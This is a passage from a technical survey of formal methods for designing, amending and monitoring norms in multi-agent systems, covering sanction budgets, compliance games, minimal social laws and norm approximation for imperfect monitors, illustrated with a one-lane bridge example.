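In the run (a,a), (w,a), (w,w), (w,b), (w,a), the norm first comes into force in (w,a), because A has started waiting while B is away. In (w,w) B is no longer away, but the norm still applies. B then enters first, so the run reaches the forbidden state (w,b) before the deadline, and B incurs q there. When B leaves, the run returns to (w,a) and the norm comes into force again. If B keeps crossing in this loop while A waits, B therefore incurs one fine per round.

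In the run (a,a), (a,w), (w,w), (w,b), B arrives first, so the norm never comes into force and B incurs no fine, even though this run also reaches (w,b). The state alone therefore doesn't determine whether B has violated the norm. A checker has to examine the run that led to it, but the modeller no longer has to split (w,w) by order of arrival.

The temporal-logic definition of a violation needs the past operator "since". The formula printed in 2013 required that nothing forbidden had happened since the trigger, up to and including the present state. A violation in the present state contradicts that requirement, so the formula covered only norms broken at the moment they came into force. The survey in Villata's issue corrects this by evaluating "since" at the previous state.

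### What a normative update does to the runs

To add norms to a system, Alechina and colleagues unfold the transition system into the tree of all its runs. They mark each violating state with the sanction of the norm violated there. Violations of regimented norms get a special mark, and the update removes every run that contains this mark. Runs with only ordinary sanctions stay in the tree.

Removing whole runs differs from deleting single transitions. Suppose the authority regiments the politeness rule, "do not enter while the other vehicle is waiting". Every run through (w,w), where both vehicles are waiting, goes on to break this rule, so the update removes all such runs and makes (w,w) unreachable. To achieve this, the authority would have to stop the second vehicle from joining the queue, because a barrier at the bridge entrance would still let both vehicles wait.

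The conditions of these norms refer only to physical facts, so one norm's fine cannot trigger another norm, such as a duty to pay a surcharge. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) adds operators to CTL* that track violations, so a modeller can link norms to each other and handle repeated violations. Reparation chains, which are ordered lists of fallback duties, serve a similar purpose. The update also assumes that the authority notices every violation, but a real monitor may miss some.

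### Two questions about a budget

CTL with sanctions (CTLS) adds a budget Z to the quantifier "on some path". E≤Z means there is a path on which no fine occurs more often than Z allows. A budget of zero leaves only the paths on which nobody incurs a fine, and an unlimited budget gives ordinary CTL. Alechina and colleagues use the logic to ask whether agents can reach a desirable state within a budget, and whether they can reach an undesirable state only by exceeding one.

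Suppose a second norm on the bridge carries a collision fine, c. It comes into force when exactly one vehicle is on the bridge, forbids both from being there, and ends when the bridge is empty. From (w,a), where A has just started waiting, the answers are:

| Question | Budget | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can B get onto the bridge before A? | No fines | No |
| Can B get onto the bridge before A? | One q | Yes, by jumping the queue once |
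| Can the vehicles collide? | No fines | No |
| Can the vehicles collide? | Any number of q, no c | No |
| Can the vehicles collide? | One c | Yes, if A enters and B follows |

In symbols, the second row is E≤{q} ((not onA) U onB), and the fourth is the failure of E≤{∞·q} F (onA and onB).

Fines exceed a budget if there are more of at least one kind than the budget allows. The logic counts fines of each kind and does not add up their amounts, so a single fine of kind c exceeds a budget of a thousand fines of kind q, even if c is one euro and q is fifty. A designer who cares about money has to convert amounts into numbers of fines.

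The budget also covers the whole path, including the part after the goal, so later fines count too. If B could cross without a fine today but could not avoid one next week, the crossing would exceed a budget of zero.

Alechina and colleagues handle several agents by attaching budgets to the strategies of ATL. Each norm binds a specified agent, and only fines on a group's members count towards that group's budget.

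### Why history makes checking hard

A checker can evaluate a CTL formula on an explicit model in polynomial time, but for CTLS with conditional norms the problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is harder because whether a norm is in force depends on earlier events. Each norm is either in force or not, so with twenty norms a single physical state can occur in about a million normative situations. A checker that treated each of these combinations as a separate state could need exponentially many states.

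The proof of hardness uses this memory to encode logical puzzles of the form "there is a value of p1 such that for every value of p2 there is a value of p3 ...". A run first sets each variable to true or false. Both values lead to the same next state, so the physical state does not record which was set. The run then works through the parts of a logical formula until it reaches one variable, and sets that variable again. Two norms per variable impose a fine if the second value differs from the first. Whether the run can finish successfully without a fine therefore depends on values set many steps earlier.

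The problem is in PSPACE because a checker can guess one run at a time and store only its current position, the norms in force and the fines so far. Alechina and colleagues also give a more concrete method, which translates the budgets into CTL* with past operators and in practice takes time exponential in the length of the formula. The version for several agents is also in PSPACE.

### Adding a norm with its own fine

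Suppose the authority adds a norm with a new fine and leaves the old norms and budgets unchanged. The new norm adds marks to some runs but doesn't remove any old ones, because the old norms depend only on physical facts. So any path that fits a budget after the amendment also fit it before.

The argument is the same as for tightening, with affordable paths in place of legal ones. If no affordable path led to a collision before, none does now, so the second kind of guarantee survives. The first kind can fail, because the new fine may push every path to the goal over budget.

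For example, B can reach the bridge from (a,a) without a fine. If the authority introduces a toll t each time B moves from waiting onto the bridge, B can no longer cross on a budget of zero, but it can still cross on a budget of one t. A collision is still guaranteed to cost at least one c.

If the designer also raises the budget to allow any number of tolls, the same paths remain affordable, so both kinds of answer stay the same. Raising the budget doesn't help with a regimented norm, because it can't restore a run that the update has removed. Repealing a fined norm has the opposite effect to adding one. Goals within a budget stay within it, but the designer has to recheck whether bad states have become affordable.

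### When only some agents comply

Fines may fail to deter, so a designer may want to know how much compliance is needed to guarantee a goal. Ågotnes and colleagues call a group of agents *sufficient* if the goal holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not other agents do. They call a group *necessary* if the goal holds only when all its members comply.

In the conference example, every agent will repeatedly hold everything it needs if Agents 1, 2 and 3 follow the rules, or if Agents 1, 2 and 4 do. Agents 1 and 2 are both necessary because either could break the rules and keep the only printer forever.

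The *resilience* of a rule set is the largest number of defectors it tolerates, whoever they are. It is zero in this example because Agent 1 can defeat the goal alone. If Agent 1 leaves the conference, the system becomes *2-robust*, meaning that the goal holds exactly when at least two agents comply. Three agents remain, so the resilience rises to one although the rules are the same.

In the bridge example, suppose only A obeys the base rule. This removes only the transition in which A enters while B is on the bridge. B can still enter while A is on the bridge, so a collision remains possible. Compliance by both vehicles is necessary to prevent a collision, so the resilience is zero.

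The result is the same for the replacement rule, "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away", but only the base rule keeps a compliant A from causing a collision. Under the replacement, A can start waiting legally, B can then join the queue illegally and enter first, and A may legally follow B onto the bridge.

If the authority instead tightens the base rule so that A may never enter, A's compliance alone prevents collisions. Adding prohibitions can only remove paths, so a sufficient group stays sufficient if the goal concerns all paths and the rules remain reasonable. But a necessary group can stop being necessary, as B does here.

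Checking whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, because additional compliance can make a possibility goal fail, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially. For a goal about all paths, the worst case is that nobody outside the group complies, so one polynomial-time check is enough. Checking necessity is also co-NP-complete in general. For a goal about all paths, it is enough to test each case in which one member of the group defects and everyone else complies. If the goal fails in every case, the whole group is necessary.

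Even for such goals, checking resilience is still slow if the checker tries every group. With twenty agents, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten defectors. It is harder still to decide whether any rule set exists for which a given reliable group is sufficient. That problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where problems have the form "there is a choice such that for every reply ...".

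Some guarantees depend on more than how many agents comply or whether a fixed group does. For example, an engineer may claim that a system will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues' logic of norm compliance can express such conditions on who complies. It can also express that a second group starts complying later, but not that anyone stops, because the logic can only add to the set of compliant agents.

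### When compliance has to be worthwhile

Whether agents comply may depend on what they gain by it. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) gives each agent a ranked list of CTL goals. An agent's payoff is the number of ranks it gains compared with having no rules.

In their example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. A norm requires the holder to hand it over at every step, so on every legal path the agents take turns. Each agent chooses in advance whether to comply, with these payoffs for Agent 1 and Agent 2:

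| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are better off under full compliance than without the norm. But if Agent 2 complies, Agent 1 gains by defecting, because it can keep the resource as long as it likes while Agent 2 always hands it back. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Of the four combinations, only full compliance is not an equilibrium.

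Testing whether full compliance with a given norm is an equilibrium takes polynomial time, because it only requires comparing each agent's payoff from complying with its payoff from defecting alone. Deciding whether a non-empty norm with this property exists is NP-complete, even for two agents.

*Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) adds sanctions to this kind of analysis. Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome. In the paper's model, one rule classifies a state as a violation, such as being parked without having paid, and another attaches a consequence, such as a fine of 50 euros. Each agent has a list of LTL formulas with payoffs, and receives the payoff of the first formula that a path satisfies. The norms *implement* the designer's goal if every Nash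 equilibrium leads to a path that meets that goal.

Suppose that both vehicles are waiting at the bridge, A arrived first, and it is B's turn to move. The modeller has split (w,w) by order of arrival, because agents in this model choose their actions from the current state alone. B's driver has this list:

1. B gets onto the bridge before A and never incurs a fine: payoff 3.
2. B gets onto the bridge and never incurs a fine: payoff 2.
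3. B gets onto the bridge: payoff 1.
4. Anything else: payoff 0.

With a fine for queue-jumping, B earns 1 by jumping and 2 by waiting for A to cross, so B waits. If the authority replaces the fine with a written warning, jumping earns B 3, so B jumps. The amendment changes neither the prohibited steps nor the legal paths, and on every legal path the vehicles still cross in order of arrival. Under all the earlier results on tightening and loosening, the two versions would count as the same rule set, but only the version with the fine implements the goal.

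This kind of check depends on knowing what the agents want. A driver who ranks speed above money would jump the queue under either version. Bulling and Dastani therefore let the designer list several possible combinations of preferences, and the norms must work for each of them. They acknowledge that norms can steer agents almost arbitrarily, because a sanction may change any fact in a state, including the facts that agents care about. They suggest limiting sanctions to certain facts, which would make the mechanism weaker but more natural.

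Deciding whether given norms implement a goal is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the checker must show that for every combination of strategies that misses the goal, some agent could gain by deviating. Deciding whether any suitable norms exist is complete for the third level, because the norms must also be chosen. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) note that these results are in line with those for related problems, and propose an executable language for specifying environments with norms.

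The requirement that every equilibrium be good is vacuously true if an amendment leaves the game with no equilibrium, so a designer has to check separately that one exists. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* makes a corresponding distinction between using norms to create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour and using them to eliminate the equilibria without it. It also assigns costs to the norms, because the authority may pay for some restrictions once and for others each time they apply.

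## Finding the least restrictive rules that meet a goal

Closing the bridge and applying the base rule both prevent collisions, but the base rule leaves the drivers far more freedom. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, argue that a law should restrict agents only as far as its purpose requires. Agents with more legal options can adapt better when their goals, abilities or surroundings change, and a less restrictive law may be easier to enforce. They concede that flexibility matters little in some systems, where a designer may prefer to leave the agents few choices.

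### Effectiveness, feasibility and synthesis

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, in *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, treat a social law as a pair. It consists of an objective, written as an ATL formula, and a constraint, which states where each action is forbidden. The constraint must leave every agent something to do. They distinguish three problems:

- *Effectiveness*: given a system, an objective and a constraint, does the objective always hold once the constraint is in force?
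- *Feasibility*: given only a system and an objective, is there any constraint that makes the law effective?
- *Synthesis*: produce such a constraint, or answer that none exists.

Checking effectiveness takes polynomial time and checking feasibility is NP-complete, as with known and unknown rule sets in normative temporal logic. Feasibility is still NP-complete if the objective uses only "on all paths", but checking it takes polynomial time if the objective is a plain condition on states, such as "the trains are not both in the tunnel". Such an objective is feasible exactly if all the agents together could keep the condition true forever, which an ATL model checker can decide.

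The equivalence fails for some objectives about abilities. Suppose the objective is that p holds and that agent i can eventually make p false. The designer would delete every state in which p is false to make p hold, but then agent i could never make p false.

An effective law can still be far too strict. In an example with two trains and a tunnel, a ban on all movement would prevent crashes. To exclude such a ban, van der Hoek and colleagues add to the objective that each train must be able to reach the tunnel, enter it without a crash and leave again. More than one constraint may still meet this objective, so the designer also needs a way to compare them.

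### What "fewest" can mean

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a law *useful* if it guarantees the safety goals and leaves each agent a plan that is certain to reach each of its own goals, whatever the other agents legally do. A useful law is *minimal* if no other useful law is smaller. They compare laws informally by the behaviour each permits, and in their computational model by the actions each prohibits in each state.

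These two comparisons give different answers for the bridge. Suppose the only goal is to prevent collisions. The rule "Do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away" forbids four transitions, and lifting any one of these prohibitions makes a collision possible, so the rule is minimal in terms of prohibitions. But it is needlessly strict in terms of behaviour, because the base rule permits every path from (a,a) that this rule permits, and others as well. The table compares the two rules by these and some other standards.

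| Standard | A rule set is better if it | Better rule on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | permits all the paths the other permits, and more | Base rule |
| Prohibitions | forbids only part of what the other forbids | Neither, since they share no forbidden transition |
| Number | forbids fewer transitions | Base rule, with 2 against 4 |
| Simplicity | requires agents to distinguish fewer situations | Neither |
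| Least change | differs less from the rules now in force | Whichever is in force |
| Cost | is cheaper to announce, monitor and enforce | Depends on the prices |

To define simplicity, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz group an agent's states by the actions the law permits in them. One law is simpler than another if it merges some groups without splitting any. On a two-lane country road, for example, the rule "overtake only if nobody is coming" depends on the driver seeing oncoming cars. At night or with poor headlamps, a ban on overtaking may work better because drivers can follow it without looking. Simple laws also keep working when a sensor fails. On the bridge, the base rule requires a driver to look before entering, and the other rule requires the driver to look before joining the queue, so neither is simpler.

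Minimality and simplicity can conflict. In one of Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's examples, robots move around a ring of stations, and each can step clockwise, step back or stay put. The law "always move clockwise" prevents collisions and gets every robot to every station, and the robots can follow it without sensors. A looser law lets a robot stay put unless another robot is directly behind it, and lets it step back if the two stations behind it are free. This law is minimal, but the robots need sensors to follow it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for the ring is both minimal and simple. For robots on a square grid, they find a law that is both.

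A simple law permits an agent the same actions in every state. Deciding whether a useful simple law exists is NP-hard, even for two agents with one goal each.

In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge propose choosing the law that achieves the objective with the least change to the status quo. They argue that people are more likely to accept such a law. By this standard, an authority that already uses the stricter bridge rule should keep it, even though the base rule would give drivers more freedom.

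If a designer assigns a burden to each prohibition and a value to each goal, they can instead look for the rule set that best balances the two. That rule set may abandon a goal if the prohibitions needed to secure it impose a burden greater than the goal's value.

### An algorithm for safety goals

For a safety goal on an explicit model, a short procedure finds the rules that permit the most behaviour:

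1. Start with all states except the bad ones.
2. Remove every state that has no step to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more is removed.
4. Forbid every step from a remaining state to a removed one.

The states that remain are exactly those from which the agents could avoid the bad states forever. If the initial state is not among them, no reasonable rule set can secure the goal.

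In the bridge example, the procedure starts with the eight states other than (b,b). Each has a transition to another of the eight, so step 2 removes nothing. In (w,b), for instance, B can leave. Only the two transitions into (b,b) lead out of the set, and forbidding them gives exactly the base rule.

This rule set permits every path that any other collision-preventing rule set permits. Under any reasonable rule set that makes collisions impossible from (a,a), every state the vehicles can reach has an infinite legal path that avoids (b,b), so the procedure keeps that state. The vehicles therefore never leave the set of kept states, and all their paths are legal under the base rule too.

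The answer is unique only on the states that the vehicles can reach. Prohibitions in (b,b) have no effect, because the vehicles never reach that state. This is also why a designer can't find the least restrictive rules by intersecting two safe rule sets. For the base rule and "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away", the intersection is empty. The second rule permits a vehicle to enter an occupied bridge, but only in states that the rule itself makes unreachable. Allowing every step that either rule permits in the states reachable under that rule gives the base rule.

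Uniqueness also depends on only one vehicle moving at a time. In the example from van der Hoek and colleagues, two trains move simultaneously, so when both are waiting, either may enter alone but they may not enter together. A constraint that forbids actions to individual trains has to hold one of them back. Theirs stops the eastbound train, but it could equally stop the westbound one, and neither version is less restrictive than the other. A law that forbade only the joint move would avoid choosing between the trains, but a driver could not follow it without knowing what the other driver was about to do.

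### Steps that no rule can prevent

Control engineers have a closely related theory for machines called supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s. A supervisor watches a machine and can disable controllable steps, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The engineer looks for a *maximally permissive* supervisor, which disables a step only if the specification requires it.

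The procedure above needs one change to handle uncontrollable steps. It must also remove any state from which an uncontrollable step leads out of the remaining set. Suppose that B's driver ignores all rules, so that every step B takes is uncontrollable. The procedure then runs as follows:

- It first excludes (b,b).
- It removes (b,w), because B may enter while A is on the bridge.
- It removes (b,a), because B may start waiting there.
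- It removes nothing else, which leaves the six states in which A is off the bridge.

The resulting rules forbid the three ways A can enter the bridge. The analysis of partial compliance showed that if A is barred from the bridge, A's compliance alone prevents collisions. The procedure also shows that no less restrictive rule for A would be enough.

Besides safety, supervisory control usually requires that the machine can always still finish its task. This "always still possible" goal also has a unique least restrictive rule set. Suppose that under each of two rule sets, the goal can be reached from every reachable state. If we allow every step that either rule set permits in its own reachable states, we can reach only states that were already reachable under one of them, so the goal can still be reached from all of these states.

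### Why liveness goals have no unique answer

Suppose the authority keeps the base rule and wants to guarantee, without any fairness assumption, that B eventually crosses whenever it waits. B can wait forever only if A endlessly repeats one loop, entering the bridge from (w,w), leaving it from (b,w) and rejoining the queue from (a,w).

Forbidding any one of these three steps breaks the loop. But if A may not leave the bridge in (b,w), nobody can move there, because the base rule already keeps B from entering. That leaves two options:

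- "B goes first when both wait" forbids the step from (w,w) to (b,w).
- "A may not join the queue while B waits" forbids the step from (a,w) to (w,w).

Under either rule, B enters at most three steps after it starts waiting. Each rule forbids one transition beyond those the base rule forbids, and each permits paths that the other forbids. The procedure for safety can't choose between them, because a rule that permits everything either one permits restores the loop.

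A rule with memory could let A enter at most once while B is waiting, or at most twice, or at most a thousand times. Each of these rules guarantees that B crosses, and each is less restrictive than the one before, but the limit can always be raised. The designer can loosen any rule set with memory that guarantees B's crossing. To do so, the designer permits one more step that the base rule allows and gives B priority from then on, so no minimal rule set exists in this setting. In the finite model of Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, by contrast, a minimal law exists whenever a useful one does, though there may be more than one.

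### Removing one prohibition at a time

A natural way to find a minimal law is to start with a useful one and drop prohibitions until no more can be dropped. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that even a single step of this process is NP-hard, namely deciding whether a useful law stays useful without its prohibition of a given action in a given state.

The difficulty arises because an agent's plan in this model can depend only on the agent's own state. In the proof, lifting the prohibition lets the second agent put the first into one of several environments that look alike at the start. The first agent then needs a single plan that reaches its goal in all of them, learning along the way which one it is in. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard. In the bridge example, the same test takes polynomial time because the model checker works with the whole state and the goals are CTL formulas.

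They also describe an easy case in which each of two agents has a fixed plan that the law must protect. Their algorithm starts with no prohibitions, follows one agent's plan step by step and tracks every state the other agent could have reached by each step. It forbids the other agent an action only if that action would prevent the first from following its plan. It then swaps the roles and repeats the process, producing a minimal law in polynomial time.

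Dropping a prohibition can disrupt agents even if the law stays useful. Suppose two agents each choose between actions *a* and *b*, and both reach their goals unless the first chooses *b* and the second chooses *a*. If the law forbids the first agent to choose *b*, the second succeeds with either action. If the law then drops this prohibition, the second agent can still guarantee success, but only by choosing *b*. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore define a *minimally preserving* law as one where any further loosening would make the law useless or spoil a plan that was certain to work. Such a law need not be minimal. When a rule is relaxed, this standard protects agents that keep following their old plans.

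### Searching for laws with planning software

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) describes a program that searches for suitable laws. STRIPS is a format for planning problems that describes each action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. Each agent makes its own plan in advance, and a scheduler decides who acts next. A law is *robust* if each agent has a plan for its goal, and every combination of such plans succeeds in every order the scheduler might choose.

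The program starts with no prohibitions and adds them one by one. It tests each candidate law by using existing planning software to search for a schedule in which the agents' plans conflict. If the software proves that no such schedule exists, and each agent can still reach its goal, the law is robust.

With 800 possible actions there are 2^800 candidate laws, so Nir and colleagues prune the search in two ways. First, any robust law must forbid at least one action in each conflict the planner finds, since otherwise that conflict could still happen. If a conflict involves 30 actions, the program needs to consider only 30 additions to the law instead of 800. Second, if a law prevents some agent from reaching its goal, so does every law that forbids more, so the program can skip those stricter laws. Both methods rely on the effects of tightening a law, and if robust laws exist, neither method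 eliminates all of them.

They tested eight versions of the search on 91 problems from five domains, including taxis, delivery drivers and planetary rovers. The best version solved 18 problems and the worst solved 9. Together, the eight versions solved 22, four of them by proving that no robust law exists. On these 22 problems the versions generated 51,965 candidate laws, and the second kind of pruning ruled out 7,783 of them without running the planner.

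The faster versions often returned much longer laws. On one air travel problem, a breadth-first search, which tries all shorter laws before longer ones, took about 17 minutes to find a law with 4 prohibitions. The version that solved the most problems took about 6 minutes but returned 20 prohibitions. It tends to forbid actions that have often appeared in conflicts, even if some of these prohibitions turn out to be unnecessary.

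A designer could trim such a law by testing each prohibition once. If dropping a prohibition allows a conflict, it has to stay. Dropping others later cannot make it unnecessary, because the agents' conflicting plans would remain legal. This produces a minimal law after at most 20 tests, but each test is a hard planning problem, and the law may still be longer than the shortest one.

These laws remove an action in every state. If "A enters" is a single action on the bridge, such a law can ban it or allow it, but cannot express the base rule. When the program reports that no robust law exists, it has only ruled out laws of this form. The base rule requires a *waitfor* precondition, which makes the agent check a fact and wait until it is true. Nir and colleagues leave synthesizing laws with these preconditions to future work.

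*Good Things Come to Those Who Wait* (2024) connects these preconditions to what the agents can sense, and compares settings with some sensing to "blind" ones. The comparison leads to faster ways to validate that a given law is robust, but the designer still has to supply the law.

### Amending rules that have nothing to spare

Minimal rules leave agents as much freedom as possible, but they can make the next amendment harder. By definition, dropping any prohibition from a minimal rule set breaks the goal the set was built for. If a new possibility goal fails under the current rules, adding prohibitions can't help, because doing so never creates a legal path. So the designer has to replace one prohibition with another.

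Suppose the authority has adopted the base rule and "B goes first when both wait". Vehicle A then becomes an ambulance, and the authority wants A to be able to enter next when both are waiting. Dropping B's priority would allow this, but B could then wait forever again. Replacing that priority with "A may not join the queue while B waits" lets A enter first and still ensures that B gets across. Both vehicles can now be waiting only if B joined second. A may then enter first, and B crosses after A leaves, because A can't rejoin the queue while B waits. Since the base rule stays in force, the authority only has to prove again that B always gets across.

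The choice between two minimal rule sets can also affect later amendments. Suppose the authority next wants to give A the same guarantee that B already has. If it originally chose "B goes first when both wait", adding "A goes first when both wait" leaves both vehicles stuck in (w,w). If it chose "A may not join the queue while B waits", it can add "B may not join the queue while A waits", and each vehicle is then certain to cross whenever it waits.

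Redundant rules make later repeals safer. An authority that enforces both the base rule and "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away" can drop any one of the six prohibitions without making a collision possible. But while both rules are in force, the vehicles can't queue when the bridge is occupied, even though the base rule alone would let them do so safely. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz accept that new requirements may force a redesign, and see minimal laws as a way to give agents the most freedom between redesigns.

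## Replacing a rule by one that a monitor can check

The least restrictive rule that meets a goal may be impossible to monitor. A motorway authority, for example, can't afford to measure every car's speed along the whole road. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, propose replacing such a rule with the closest one whose violations the available equipment can always detect. This loosens the rule, because drivers can then break the original in some ways without being fined.

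### What a monitor can distinguish

A program can check a conditional norm (one with a trigger, a duty and a deadline) on a fully visible path by reading the states in order and tracking only whether the norm is in force. Real equipment detects only part of each state, so Alechina and colleagues define a monitor by a finite set of yes-or-no queries about the current state, such as "is the car at position 2?". Two states are indistinguishable to a monitor if every query has the same answer in both, so k queries sort the states into at most 2^k types. Two paths are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step.

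Given a finite path and a norm, the monitor returns one of three answers:

- "violation" if every path that looks like this one violates the norm;
- "compliance" if every such path obeys it;
- "undefined" if some of these paths violate it and others obey it.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined", and imperfect otherwise. It is perfect if its queries can express the norm's trigger, duty and deadline. The same equipment can be perfect for one norm and imperfect for another. For example, a camera at the one-lane bridge might show which vehicles are on the bridge but not which are waiting. It would be perfect for the norm against collisions, but not for "first come, first served". The camera would show an empty bridge three times and then B in both the run (a,a), (w,a), (w,w), (w,b) and the run (a,a), (a,w), (w,w), (w,b), although B jumps the queue only in the first.

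In an example from Alechina and colleagues, cars on a ring road pass positions 1, 2 and 3. The speed limit between positions 1 and 3 is 60 mph, and the only possible speeds at position 2 are 60, 70 and 80 mph. Written as a prohibition, the norm comes into force at position 1, forbids a car to be at position 2 at 70 or 80, and ends at position 3. The monitor can identify the car's position, but it can only tell whether the car's speed is 80 or one of the two lower speeds. It therefore returns "violation" for a lap at 80 and "undefined" for a lap at 60 or 70. If a car drives ten laps without reaching 80, only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of speeds complies with the limit.

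### Avoiding unfair fines

Fining every driver for whom the answer is "undefined" would punish people who drove at 60. Alechina and colleagues rule this out by defining a norm n′ as an approximation of n if n′ uses only the monitor's queries and every path that violates n′ also violates n. The monitor may miss violations of n, but it never reports one that didn't happen. A norm that nobody can violate also meets this definition, so they call an approximation optimal if no other approximation catches a violation that it misses.

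The optimal approximation replaces each part of the norm with one of two formulas that the monitor can evaluate. The best *inner approximation* of a formula is true when the monitor's answers guarantee that the formula is true. The best *outer approximation* is true when the answers are compatible with the formula being true. A program can compute both by listing every possible combination of answers, then keeping those that guarantee the formula for the inner approximation and those compatible with it for the outer.

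For "at position 2 at 60 mph", no combination of answers guarantees the formula, so the inner approximation is never true. The outer approximation is "at position 2 at 60 or 70 mph". (The text of the paper gives the type for 80 mph here, but the paper's own definition gives the type for 60 or 70.)

The choice between inner and outer depends on which mistake would lead to an unfair fine:

| Part of the norm | Replacement | The wrong choice could punish someone |
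|---|---|---|
| Condition that triggers the norm | Inner | whom the norm did not bind |
| What an obligation requires | Outer | who had already done it |
| Deadline of an obligation | Inner | who still had time |
| What a prohibition forbids | Inner | who did something permitted |
| Deadline of a prohibition | Outer | for whom the prohibition had already ended |

Another of their examples shows why an obligation needs the outer approximation of what it requires. A university wants lecturers to return feedback by a deadline and sends a reminder to those who don't. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. If all proper feedback has these features, no lecturer who sent proper feedback on time gets a reminder, although a lecturer who sent a grade and a paragraph of filler on time also avoids one.

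For the speed limit, the inner approximation of "at position 2 at 70 or 80 mph" is "at position 2 at 80 mph". The enforceable norm therefore forbids only 80 mph, and the monitor detects only one of the two one-lap paths that violate the limit. The result is the same if the authority writes the limit as an obligation to be at position 2 at 60 mph before reaching position 3. The approximation then requires 60 or 70 mph, so only the lap at 80 mph violates it.

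Anyone who violates the approximation of an obligation has also violated the original. The approximation is violated only when the original obligation was certainly in force, nothing the person did since then could have fulfilled it, and the deadline has certainly arrived. The original violation may have happened earlier, because the deadline can pass before the monitor can confirm that it has, so a fair fine may be imposed late.

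### Why the approximation must work in every model

The definitions of approximation and optimality cover all transition systems that satisfy certain background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time. Alechina and colleagues considered using a single model, but an approximation chosen that way could depend on a coincidence. Suppose that on every path of the model, a visible fact p happens to hold just before the norm's invisible condition c becomes true. Replacing c with p then works perfectly in that model. But if a small change to the model lets agents reach c without p holding first, the new norm may miss violations.

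The bridge camera illustrates the same problem. "First come, first served" binds B when A is waiting and B is away, but a camera image of a single state can never confirm this, so the best approximation of the norm never comes into force. In the original model of the bridge, however, a sequence of images can sometimes prove that B jumped the queue. Suppose the images show an empty bridge in three successive states, then B, then an empty bridge in two states, then B again. Exactly one vehicle moves at each step, and B needs only two of the first three moves to get onto the bridge, so A must have made the other one by joining the queue. B then left, rejoined the queue and entered while A was still waiting.

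If the designer changes the model so that vehicles may also stay where they are, A could have been away the whole time while B paused once. A fine based on the old reasoning would then be unfair. An approximation that works in all models cannot use such inferences, but it stays fair when someone amends other rules, as long as the background facts remain true.

### Why approximation is hard to compute

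The number of combinations of answers grows exponentially with the number of queries. Alechina and colleagues show that a much faster method is unlikely to exist, because norm approximation is at least as hard as interpolation, a problem from classical logic. If a formula φ implies a formula ψ, an interpolant is a formula that follows from φ, implies ψ and uses only variables that φ and ψ share. For example, "the light is red and A is waiting" implies "the light is red or it is raining", and "the light is red" is an interpolant.

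A program that finds best outer approximations can also find interpolants. Let the monitor's queries be the variables shared by φ and ψ, with no background facts, and let φ⁺ be the best outer approximation of φ. Then φ⁺ follows from φ and implies every formula in the shared variables that follows from φ. Every interpolant of φ and ψ is such a formula and implies ψ, so φ⁺ also implies ψ and is itself an interpolant. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some pairs of formulas have only exponentially long interpolants, so even writing down the enforceable norm can take exponential time.

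### What has to be proved again

Suppose a designer has proved that drivers who avoid all fines never exceed 60 mph at position 2. The proof assumed the ideal norm, under which only the lap at 60 is free of violations. Under the enforceable norm, the lap at 70 is also free of violations, so the guarantee no longer holds. An approximation can add paths on which nobody is fined but cannot remove any, so the designer has to recheck any guarantee about all such paths, as with any loosening.

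Alechina and colleagues say that designers need to determine whether the effect of the enforceable norm is close enough to the intended one. Designers can't determine this from the share of violations that the norm misses. If the bend at position 2 is safe at 70 mph and dangerous at 80, the enforceable norm protects drivers who avoid fines as well as the ideal norm does, but not if 70 is already dangerous. A model checker can check this only if the designer states the goal separately from the speed limit.

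The answer also depends on what drivers know. A driver who believes that every speed above 60 leads to a fine may stay at 60, while one who knows the camera's limits may drive at 70. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. A cautious designer would therefore run the check with the enforceable norm, even if the authority has announced only the ideal one.

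With limited monitoring, an amendment to the rule book may have no effect on enforcement. If the authority lowers the limit from 70 to 60 mph but the camera cannot tell those two speeds apart, the enforceable norm still forbids only 80. A better camera that can tell them apart tightens the enforceable norm even though the limit stays the same, and removing a camera can loosen it. For verification, a change of equipment is therefore an amendment, and designers should check the same guarantees as after a change of wording.

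The authority could also replace the rule with a stricter one that the monitor can check. This preserves the safety guarantee, and it is fair if drivers know the new rule. Suppose cars can also drive at 50 mph and the camera can distinguish 50 from all higher speeds. Lowering the limit to 50 makes every violation visible, but it also forbids driving at 60, which was safe. In the original example, the camera can't distinguish 60 from 70, so the stricter rule would have to forbid being at position 2 at any speed, which would leave a car at position 1 with no legal step.

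### Better monitors instead of weaker rules

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the norm and combine several monitors. A monitor maps each run to the set of runs that might have taken place, and combining two monitors leaves only the runs in both sets. In one example, the norm requires that exactly one of two facts, r and s, be true at the next step. A monitor that checks only r, or only s, can never determine whether a run complies. Together, the two monitors distinguish all four possible outcomes, so the combination is perfect for the norm.

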